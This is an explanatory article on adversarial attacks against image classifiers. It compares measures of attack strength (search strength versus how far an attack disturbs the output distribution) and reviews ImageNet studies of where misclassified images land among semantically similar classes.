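# Strong and weak adversarial attacks, judged by how far they change a classifier's whole output

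## What a classifier outputs and what attacks do to it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An adversarial attack is a procedure for making one. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) use the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that might correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a small change to the right pixels.

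Researchers usually judge an attack by how many images it makes the classifier mislabel. By that measure, labeling a toy poodle "miniature poodle" counts the same as labeling it "snowmobile". The rest of the classifier's output can be very different in the two cases, but measuring that difference requires looking below the top label.

### From pixels to a ranked list

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers for each image, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any size, including negative. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

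pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, and they form the output distribution for that image. Sorting the classes from most to least probable gives the ranked list. The first class is the predicted label, and its probability is the classifier's confidence, which is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Softmax never reorders the classes, because a larger logit always gives a larger probability. It does exaggerate the differences between them, because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

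In *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank*, Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022) ran a photograph of a toy poodle from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, through VGG-19. The three highest logits were 20.328, 19.829 and 14.286, and softmax turned them into probabilities of about 0.62 for toy poodle, 0.37 for miniature poodle and 0.001 for standard poodle. The logit for toy poodle is about 0.5 above the one for miniature poodle and about 6 above the one for standard poodle, and a gap of 6 makes toy poodle about 400 times as probable as standard poodle.

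Accuracy figures leave out most of this output. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is correct, and it leaves out everything below first place. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label appears anywhere among the first five, and it leaves out the order of those five and the identity of the other four. Brama and colleagues show three attacked images that top-1 accuracy counts equally as errors. In one, the label changed from green snake to green mamba, which had ranked second for the unaltered image. In another, it changed from green snake to baseball, which had ranked 117th. In the third, it changed from harvester to hay, and the picture does contain hay.

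### Budgets, goals and transfer

An attacker who can change the whole image can change its label, so researchers cap the size of the change. This cap is called the perturbation budget, and it is measured with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels. L2 is Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels each change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to the limit. L∞ budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because image files store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction.

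*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial image. Given an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, and a budget ε, an image z is adversarial if it is a valid image, its distance from x is at most ε, and its highest-scoring class is not c.

This attack is untargeted because any label other than c counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the top label becomes a class chosen in advance. Brendel and colleagues also mention top-k misclassification, under which the original label must drop out of the first k places. Some errors may not matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, points out that a malware detector's owner may care only about malicious programs classified as benign, and not about benign programs classified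 as malicious.

Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their best method needed an average L2 change of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong digit and 6.03 to reach the hardest, so an untargeted attack that looks for small changes ends up at the easiest.

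Some attacks, called white-box attacks, need full access to the network, including its weights. An attacker without that access can train a substitute network, attack the substitute, and send the resulting images to the real target. This often works because an image that fools one model frequently fools another, which is called transfer. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios where the attacker built the images against several substitutes at once.

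### Five attacks

Experiments on output disturbance often use the same five attacks, four of which are gradient-based. These four compute how a small change to each pixel would change a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's answer is from a specified answer, and then adjust the pixels accordingly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would move the loss in the direction the attacker wants, then shifts every pixel accordingly by the same amount. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest possible change.

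Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step, it moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. The usual version starts from a random point near the original image and raises the cross-entropy loss, which for an untargeted attack is −log p of the correct class.

The L-BFGS attack is named after the optimisation algorithm that Szegedy and colleagues used in the first work on adversarial examples. It is a targeted attack that minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 change to the input and the loss for the target label. It repeats the search with different weights to find the smallest change that still produces the target label.

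The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has the same general form, but its second term is better suited to optimization. In the most effective version, that term is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target class's logit, or zero if the target's logit is already the highest. So once the target class has the highest logit, the attack only reduces the size of the change.

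The boundary attack, from Brendel and colleagues, uses only the classifier's final label, not its gradients or probabilities. The untargeted version starts from random noise that the classifier already labels differently from the original image. It then takes small random steps towards the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. It ends up very close to the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, as near to the original image as it can get.

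### Search strength

In most of this literature, a strong attack is one that seldom fails to find an error. This is search strength, which can be measured in two ways. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) splits attacks into two families along the same line. Some look for the worst error within a fixed budget, and others look for the smallest change that produces any error.

With a fixed budget, robust accuracy measures an attack's strength. It is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack lowers it further. Croce and Hein use "stronger" in this sense when they compare PGD with Auto-PGD, their variant that adjusts its step size automatically.

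Such attacks are useful in practice because a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, and a poor search can make a fragile one look robust. Croce and Hein give an example. If a network's logits are very large, softmax pushes the top probability so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes no labels, but it lets the same attack succeed far more often.

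Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, FAB, which looks for small changes, and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It pushed robust accuracy below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack then became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. The 2025 paper *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* calls it the de facto standard, but notes that this kind of evaluation still overestimates the robustness of some advanced defences, such as ensembles of networks.

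*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboard that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.4% on CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 46.7% on ImageNet at 4/255. The best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.3%. These scores are provisional, because a better attack can lower them. In RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the model with the highest AutoAttack score (44.78%) ranks second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 42.25%.

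*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four current, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. A ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger search. The stronger search therefore lowered accuracy by a further 43 images. A Swin-L, a much larger network, kept 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Accuracy doesn't measure which wrong labels the images received.

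The other measure of search strength is how little an attack changes the image. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on 250 ImageNet images by the median squared L2 change per pixel value. On VGG-19 it was 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for FGSM, 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for CW and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the boundary attack. The boundary attack is therefore the strongest of the three by this measure, even though it uses only the classifier's predicted labels.

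The two measures do not convert neatly into one another. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) complain of "incomparable definitions of optimality" among attacks. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting robust accuracy against the budget. The curve drops at a smaller budget for an attack with more search strength, whichever family the attack belongs to.

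### Output disturbance

Brama and colleagues use the same word for something else. They call an attack strong when it opens a wide gap between the classifier's predictions for the clean image and its predictions for the attacked one, and weak when the gap is narrow. The gap concerns the ranked list and the probabilities, so an attack can be weak in this sense and still succeed on every image. They add that the label is a matter of degree, and that an attack's effect on the output may have several dimensions. From here on, "strong" and "weak" without a qualifier refer to this output disturbance. (The literature has further uses of the word. The "strong-adversarial examples" of Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, are examples in which the attacker may change only a little of the feature that truly separates the classes.)

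An attack built to find the smallest change that causes an error can reasonably be credited with search strength, but it tends by design to be weak, because it stops just across the nearest boundary. Two classes have equal logits at a boundary, so just past it the old label and the new one are nearly tied at the top. The new label is often a class that was already close behind, because its logit had the smallest gap to close. This is only a tendency, since what matters is the gap in logits divided by how fast it closes as the pixels change, and a class with a much lower logit could in principle get there first if its gap closes quickly. Cinà and colleagues describe a general trade-off between keeping the change small and making the classifier confident in the wrong label.

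The same bias turns up in attacks with a fixed budget. Croce and Hein designed a loss for Auto-PGD, the difference of logits ratio, and explain that before the label flips it favours points where the runner-up has drawn level with the correct class while the third class stays behind. That is sensible if the aim is to flip as many labels as possible. (The version inside AutoAttack goes after nine target classes one at a time, but any success among them counts.)

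Brama and colleagues tested five attacks on VGG-19 with ImageNet images, using an average of about 550 pairs of clean and attacked images per attack. They kept only the successful attacks, so top-1 accuracy was zero for all five. The untargeted attacks (FGSM, the boundary attack and CW) mostly changed which class ranked first, and often just swapped the top two classes. The targeted attacks (L-BFGS and CW) changed the whole upper part of the ranking.

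In Brendel and colleagues' figures for the same architecture, the boundary attack needed less than a third of FGSM's squared change. It is clearly the stronger search method, yet both attacks belong to the weak group. The two papers used different images, so the comparison is loose. The CW result is clearer evidence, since the same algorithm appears in both groups and the difference lies in the goal the experimenters set for it.

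An attack can be strong in both senses. PGD keeps raising its loss after the label has flipped, for as long as it has steps left, so it can move the output well past the boundary. But its usual untargeted loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it does not determine which other classes gain the lost probability.

### An early scale of attacker goals

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranks attackers' goals on a scale that is close to, but not the same as, output disturbance. The lowest goal is confidence reduction, where the attacker only makes the classifier less sure. Next is misclassification into any wrong class. The third is targeted misclassification, which in this paper means producing an input, perhaps meaningless speckles, that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. The highest is source/target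 misclassification, where the attacker alters a particular existing image so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen wrong class. Current papers usually call this last goal a targeted attack.

The first entry counts a change in the probabilities as an attack even when the label stays the same. But the scale ranks goals by how much the attacker specifies beforehand, not by how far the chosen class lies from the clean output. An attack that deliberately changes the label from "toy poodle" to "miniature poodle" is at the top of the scale, two places above an untargeted attack that happens to produce "snowmobile", even though the poodle attack may barely change the output.

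### Measuring the change

Two standard quantities give the size of the gap between a clean output distribution p and an attacked one q. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It equals the amount of probability that has to move from some classes to others to turn p into q, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from clean to attacked is

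KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. It weights each class by its clean probability, so it grows large when an attack pushes the probability of a previously likely class close to zero.

An invented classifier with four classes shows both at work. Attacks A and B start from the same photograph of a toy poodle.

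| Class | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy poodle | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Miniature poodle | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| Cocker spaniel | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Snowmobile | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Total variation from clean | 0 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| KL from clean (nats) | 0 | 0.08 | 4.09 |

Each attack causes one error, so both add the same amount to the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose top label an attack changes. Attack A moved a fifth of the probability from one poodle class to the other and left the other classes unchanged. Attack B moved nearly all of the probability and exactly reversed the ranking of the classes. Almost three quarters of B's KL divergence comes from the toy poodle class, whose probability fell by a factor of 124 (0.62 × ln 124 ≈ 2.99).

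The clean column also shows why a search for the smallest change would tend to produce something like A. The difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the miniature poodle's logit is ln(0.62/0.36) ≈ 0.54 below the toy poodle's, and the snowmobile's is ln(0.62/0.005) ≈ 4.82 below it. If both gaps close at the same rate as the pixels change, the snowmobile boundary is almost nine times as far away as the miniature poodle boundary. An attack that stopped exactly at the nearer boundary and left the other two classes' probabilities unchanged would give each poodle 0.49, for a total variation of 0.13.

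A change in the output can raise KL a lot while barely affecting total variation. Suppose attack B lowered the toy poodle's probability to 0.00005 instead of 0.005 and gave the difference to the snowmobile. Total variation would rise by only about 0.005, while KL would rise by almost 2.9 nats. KL also depends on direction, and attack B's KL is 4.81 when measured from attacked to clean.

Real strong attacks don't always look like B, either. When Brama and colleagues ran a targeted CW attack on their toy poodle image, "snowmobile" became the top class with a probability of only 0.005. The attack spread the probability across so many classes that 613 of them had at least 0.001 each.

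The example doesn't show that both measures ignore how similar the classes are. If we swap the last two entries of attack B, so that the cocker spaniel gets 0.92 and the snowmobile 0.06, the attack turns the poodle into another small dog instead of a vehicle. Yet total variation is still 0.96, and KL only falls from 4.09 to 4.06. Both formulas only compare each class's probability with its value in the clean output, where the cocker spaniel was almost as improbable as the snowmobile.

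## Where attacked ImageNet images end up among similar classes

Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very similar to one another. For example, 130 of them are canines, mostly dog breeds, so an attacked photograph of a dog could be misclassified as many similar animals. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how often attacked images are misclassified into classes similar to the correct one.

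### 289,244 transferred images

They used seven classifiers: five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers, a newer design (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). They kept the 19,025 images from ImageNet's validation set that all seven classified correctly. They attacked these images with PGD and CW on one model at a time, then checked whether the attacked images also fooled the other models.

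Each attack was designed to make one model predict a selected class. A second model seldom predicted that class when given the same images, but it often predicted some other wrong class. The study examines this second outcome, called untargeted transfer, so most of the wrong labels it covers were not the attacks' targets.

In total 289,244 attacked images transferred, about 15 for each source image. PGD produced 173,549 of them and CW 115,695. The researchers then looked up each wrong label in the ranked list for the clean image. In 59.6% of cases it had been in the top three, and in 71.1% it had been in the top five. Since the correct class held first place in every one of those lists, the top five has room for only four of the 999 wrong classes. A wrong label picked at random would come from the clean top five 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717 top-five cases,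 which would be 74.6%. The percentages for separate groups in its results table only add up with 71.1%.)

They also checked whether the wrong label was the same kind of thing as the right one. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, so each class belongs to a series of broader groups. The table below gives their results for seven groups, along with the share of images that would stay in the group if the wrong label were picked at random from the other 999 classes. For a group of n classes, that share is (n − 1)/999.

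| Group | Classes | Wrong label in the same group | Random pick | Wrong label in the clean top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% | 72.2% |

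Canines have the highest rate, but they are also the largest group here. Their rate is only about seven times the random rate, compared with more than 40 times for felines. Canines also strongly affect the overall averages, because they made up 13% of the source images and 18% of the transferred ones.

In the bottom half of the table, electronic equipment has as many classes as the felines, but its images stayed in the group only an eighth of the time, and images of mechanisms hardly ever did. The last column is only slightly lower there. An attacked image of a mechanism still usually took a label that the classifier had ranked in its top five for the clean image, but WordNet puts that label in a different group. This is presumably because WordNet groups mechanisms by what they do, while a classifier can use only their appearance. A wrong label can be close to the right one in meaning or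 in the clean ranking, and in this study closeness in the ranking was much more general across groups.

About the same share of wrong labels came from the model's top five classes for the clean image under PGD (71.5%) as under CW (70.5%). The share varied more between models. For images of living things, it was 86.8% for AlexNet, 62.0% for ViT-Large and 55.6% for ViT-Base. But the wrong labels for dogs were other canines at least as often on the transformers (85.7% for ViT-Base and 88.4% for ViT-Large) as on AlexNet (81.7%). On ViT-Large, at least a fifth of the wrong labels for dogs must have been other canines from below the clean top five.

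These numbers are poor estimates of the rates for attacks in general, for several reasons. The PGD budget was 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests. The researchers chose it to get plenty of transfers. The study left out images that fooled only the model they were built against. The source images were probably easy, since even AlexNet classified them correctly. Each attack also stopped once it had produced an adversarial example, which favors whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Finally, the study tracked only the new top label, not where the original label ended up. Even if the new label had ranked second for the clean image, the original label could now rank second or 500th.

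Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) avoided the first two problems, though on much smaller images. They ran untargeted PGD directly against each network with a budget of 8/255, and counted how many of the wrong labels stayed in the image's coarse class. CIFAR-10 has two coarse classes, animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 has 20. For a normally trained network, 80.0% of the errors under attack stayed in the coarse class on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on CIFAR-100. They give the chance rates as 50% and 5%.

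The same count for the mistakes the network makes without any attack gave 84.5% and 33.7%. Two adversarially trained networks gave similar results, with gaps of at most about eight points. PGD makes a network wrong far more often, but the errors are similar in kind to its ordinary ones.

### Shared features and the nearest boundary

A simplified classifier shows why this happens. Suppose it measures four features in a photograph of a toy poodle: 5 for "dog", 1 for "toy size", 0.5 for "miniature size" and 0 for "machine". The logit for toy poodle is the dog feature plus the toy-size feature, or 6. The logit for miniature poodle is the dog feature plus the miniature-size feature, or 5.5. Snowmobile uses only the machine feature, so its logit is 0.

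An attacker can make the two poodle logits equal by lowering toy size by 0.25 and raising miniature size by 0.25, an L2 change of about 0.35. The dog feature adds 5 to both logits and cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need to change it. If miniature poodle is removed from the list of classes, the smallest change that makes the two remaining logits equal is to lower dog and toy size by 2 each and raise machine by 2, which puts both logits at 2. This L2 change is about 3.46, almost ten times as large, and the only possible error is "snowmobile".

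In a classifier like this one, which just adds up weighted features, the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where w is the list of weights that a class gives to the features. Overlap makes the top of this fraction smaller, because an image that scores high for one class also scores high for the other. It makes the bottom smaller too, since similar classes have similar weights, and that slows the attacker down a little. In the toy example the snowmobile's gap is 12 times the miniature poodle's, but its boundary is only about 10 times as far away. Deep networks are not linear, so for them the formula is only an approximation for small changes.

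Some evidence suggests that real networks behave this way. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) averaged the internal features of each CIFAR-10 class and measured the distances between the averages. Animals lay close to other animals and vehicles close to other vehicles, more clearly in adversarially trained networks than in normally trained ones. When they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with PGD, they could fairly easily make it mistake one animal for another, but almost never a vehicle for an animal. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) used distances between classes to predict where FGSM would send an image, and found that this removed much of the uncertainty about the wrong label. They tested only datasets with ten classes.

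Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, examined which features the original and predicted classes share. They attacked a ResNet-152 with an iterative version of FGSM, then passed its internal features to a second classifier, which predicts attributes such as "brown wing" and picks the class whose known attributes match best. On one of their datasets, which has 200 bird species and 312 attributes, untargeted attacks moved images to the nearest wrong species. In one example, the old and new species both had brown wings, long wings and a long tail. When the researchers targeted a randomly chosen species instead, it and the original species had few attributes in common.

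They also used two datasets with coarser classes, one of 50 animals and another of 230 classes that include fruit. On these datasets, an untargeted attack did not necessarily lead to the most similar class, and the old and new classes shared fewer attributes. For example, one attacked image of a strawberry was classified as a mango. These comparisons use only a few images, but they fit the toy example. If no other class is similar to the right one, even the smallest successful attack has to produce a label with a quite different meaning.

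An attack can change the label without much changing the evidence for it. On the two coarser datasets, attacks moved the predicted attributes by less than the distance between the true attributes of the original and new classes. On the bird dataset, the two distances were similar. A very different new label on a coarse dataset may therefore come from a fairly small change inside the network, so it is weak evidence that the attack was strong.

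Similar classes may also make it harder for an attacker to force one particular label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack whose only substitute network is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.1% on ImageNet. The paper links the drop to the many similar labels in ImageNet. Similar labels can't fully explain it, because CIFAR-100 has plenty of them too. CIFAR-100 also has smaller images and a tenth as many classes, and these differences may also contribute.

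### Do distant classes need a different trick?

*Heat and Blur* (Brama and Grinshpoun, 2020) argues that some attacks use features already in the picture, even when the photograph shows no trace of the target class. One might instead expect these attacks to rely on something more abstract, such as regions of the input space where the network never learned to give sensible answers, because the photograph seems to contain nothing for them to amplify.

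Their evidence comes from heat maps of the pixels that support a given label. To make one, they divide the output for that label among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each neuron contributed. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels. The versions they used also contrast the chosen class with the others, so the map shows which pixels favor that class specifically.

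Earlier work had found that when the target class resembles the original, the map concentrates on features the two share. Brama and Grinshpoun show three attacks on VGG-19 towards very different classes, one made with CW and two with L-BFGS, where the maps for the wrong labels look like objects from those classes. They conclude that at least some attacks of this kind shift the network's attention from the main object to minor features that resemble the target.

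This is suggestive, but three pictures are too few to show how common it is, and the authors acknowledge that such heat maps don't always come out as expected. The maps also come from the attacked images, so the attack itself could have added a shape that appears in them. The bird experiment also points the other way. Gulshad and colleagues used an object detector to look for the predicted attributes in each picture. In images pushed towards random species, it generally could not find the attributes that distinguish the wrong species. Perhaps VGG-19 responds to faint outlines that a detector trained on ordinary objects would ignore, but neither study tested that.

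### When a swap is an error

Brama and Grinshpoun point out that when an attack changes the label of the harvester photograph to "hay", the new label is also true of the picture. The attack has only changed which of two correct descriptions the classifier ranks first. ImageNet gives each image a single label, so its scoring counts "hay" as an error.

Swapping one dog breed for another is different because the new label is false. Whether that matters depends on what the classifier is for. Labeling a toy poodle "miniature poodle" would matter to a breeder but not to someone counting dogs in a park. Brama and Grinshpoun give the example of an attacker who disguises a weapon as an animal to fool a system that looks for weapons in images. A defense still succeeds there if it changes the label back to a weapon, even the wrong kind. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that, in driving, mistaking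 a pedestrian for a car is much more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus.

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of the label changes in their data plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes. That seems right for security claims, which concern the harm an attacker could do, but it is less convincing as a claim about the classifier. All seven models had labeled every clean image correctly, so each could tell the breeds apart before the attack changed the pixels.

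### Counting success by category

One remedy is to count an attack as successful only if the new label falls outside a broader category that contains the correct label. Ma and colleagues call an image that passes this test a hierarchical adversarial example.

Such a rule would sharply cut many reported success rates. If the category for dogs were "canine", it would throw out 45,089 of the 53,294 transferred dog images in the ImageNet study, but it would throw out only 45 of the 2,814 images of mechanisms if their category were "mechanism". The same attacks would then look weak against dogs and almost as strong as before against mechanisms, although the share of wrong labels that come from the model's top five classes for the clean image differs by only 12 points between the two groups.

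Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, built a test of this kind from WordNet. They removed categories that were too broad to be useful, then chose a suitable level on each remaining branch. Under this test, an image of a great white shark labeled "tiger shark" no longer counts as a successful attack. Their attacks use an image generator to make a new picture from a written description, rather than altering a photograph, and steer the generator so that classifiers get the picture wrong.

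They compared five methods, each built against four substitute setups, and averaged the success rates over six classifiers. Moving from exact labels to categories lowered the rate in 16 of the 20 combinations and raised it by up to five percentage points in the other four. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, their own method fell from 62.0% to 47.9%, and MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, fell from 41.5% to 22.8%. With a ConvNeXt network as the substitute, AdvDiff, which also uses an image generator, fell from 44.4% to 3.2%.

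They generated new pictures for the category test, using a different written description. Rescoring the same pictures could not have produced a rise, since every label outside the category is also a wrong exact label. Their success rate also counts only cases where a matching picture made without the attack gets a correct label, which is easier for a category than for an exact class. The drops therefore reflect both stricter scoring and a different task.

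Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, provide a closer comparison for CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a fox" and choosing the best match, so the same model can work with exact classes or with broader ones. They took a version of CLIP that had been through adversarial training and attacked it with AutoAttack. When the attack aimed at exact classes, accuracy on those classes fell from 52.6% to 37.6%, a loss of 15 points. Accuracy on the broader classes fell only from 61.8% to 55.3% under attacks of the same kind. More than half of the damage disappears when near misses stop counting. (In another row of the same table, a model scores slightly higher under attack than on clean images, so small differences in these figures may not mean much.)

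The broader classes were not much safer. When Dong and colleagues aimed the attack at them directly, accuracy fell to 47.2%, again a loss of about 15 points. An ordinary untargeted attack can have a low category-level success rate because its objective is met by any wrong class, including one in the same category.

The result also depends on how classes are grouped into categories. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues followed WordNet, and their example category "car" includes both taxis and freight cars, which don't look much alike. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP's measure of label similarity was better than WordNet's at identifying distant labels that are hard for an attack to reach.

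No set of categories solves the problem with the harvester image, though. Hay is not a machine, so a rule that ignores confusion among machines would still count "hay" as a successful attack, even though the label is correct. Recognizing that it is correct requires a list of everything in the picture.

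## Attacks aimed at similar and dissimilar classes

Untargeted attacks on ImageNet mostly end at a class similar to the correct one, so a researcher who wants a dissimilar class has to target it. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) explained that they chose a target because attacks that only make the correct class less probable can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. They thought untargeted attacks were good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have only ten classes, all quite distinct.

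### The least likely class

Their target was whichever class the network ranked last for the clean image. For a well-trained classifier, this class usually looks nothing like the correct one, so a dog might become an airplane. Starting from the clean image, the attack repeats one update:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL)))

Here y_LL is the least likely class, which stays the same throughout, and J is the cross-entropy loss for that class, −log p(y_LL). Stepping against the gradient of this loss, ∇J, makes that class more probable. The step size α is one intensity level out of 255. Clip keeps the image inside the budget, as in PGD. With a budget of 16/255, the attack ran for 20 steps.

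Kurakin and colleagues compared the least-likely-class attack with FGSM and with an untargeted attack that uses the same small steps to raise the loss of the correct class. They tested each attack on 102 randomly chosen images. The least-likely-class attack has the most demanding goal of the three, and at a perturbation size of 16/255 it also caused the most errors. The top-1 accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, was 1.0% under this attack, compared with 28.4% under the untargeted iterative attack and 36.3% under FGSM.

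Top-5 accuracy was 58.8%, 31.4% and 1.0% respectively. About a third of FGSM's errors left the correct class in second to fifth place, while none of the least-likely-class attack's errors did. But both accuracy figures count any wrong label as an error, so they don't measure how often the network chose the least likely class.

The researchers then printed the attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photos. Among images that had fooled the network, this restored the correct label for 12.5% of those made with FGSM, 40.4% of those made with the untargeted iterative attack and 72.2% of those made with the least-likely-class attack, which had disturbed the digital output most. They suggest that the iterative attacks depend on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing tend to destroy.

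### What a harder target costs

Carlini and Wagner defined their targets by how hard they were to reach. They attacked an image towards many wrong classes and reported the class that needed the smallest change (the best case for the attacker) and the one that needed the largest (the worst case). The worst-case class is not necessarily the one ranked last. The average case was a wrong class picked at random. For ImageNet, they saved time by trying 100 random classes per image instead of all 999.

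The table shows the average change each attack needed on 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. CW has a separate version for each norm. The table also gives the success rate for attacks that didn't always reach their target.

| Attack | Measure of change | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CW | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
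| CW | L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| CW | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | never reached |

CW reached every target, but the hardest ones took about seven times the L2 change of the easiest and more than 100 times as many pixels. (Even 5,200 pixels is only about 6% of the image.)

With the easiest targets, all three L∞ attacks needed a change of 0.004, or one intensity level out of 255. This is the smallest change an image file can store, so no attack could have done better. With random targets, FGSM succeeded for only 2% of images, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for a step size that would work. FGSM computes a single direction at the clean image, and apparently that direction seldom leads to a chosen distant class at any step size. A test with only easy targets would have made FGSM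 look as good as the iterative attacks.

The paper describes its measurements inconsistently. The table's headings are "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", but the text describes the easiest and hardest of the 100 sampled classes. If the text is right, the real spread is probably wider, because the other 899 classes may include easier or harder targets than any in the sample.

### Five attacks, two kinds of target

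Neither of these experiments chose targets by meaning. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) did so in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*. For each ImageNet class, they looked up the most similar and the least similar of the other classes, then used that pair as targets for every image of the class. They had four ways of measuring similarity:

- WordNet, using the Wu-Palmer score. This is twice the depth of the most specific group that contains both classes, divided by the sum of the two classes' own depths in the hierarchy.
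- BERT, a language model.
- TinyLLAMA, a small text-generating model.
- CLIP, using only the part that reads text.

The last three turn each class name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

The experiments used FGSM, CW, PGD, MIM and SPSA to attack three classifiers (EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2). MIM, also called MI-FGSM, uses momentum, so each step also takes earlier gradients into account. SPSA estimates the gradient by shifting the pixels at random and measuring how the output changes.

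For every combination, they reported the fooling rate and the targeted success rate, which is the share of images that receive the target label:

TSR = (1/N) Σ 1(label after attack = target)

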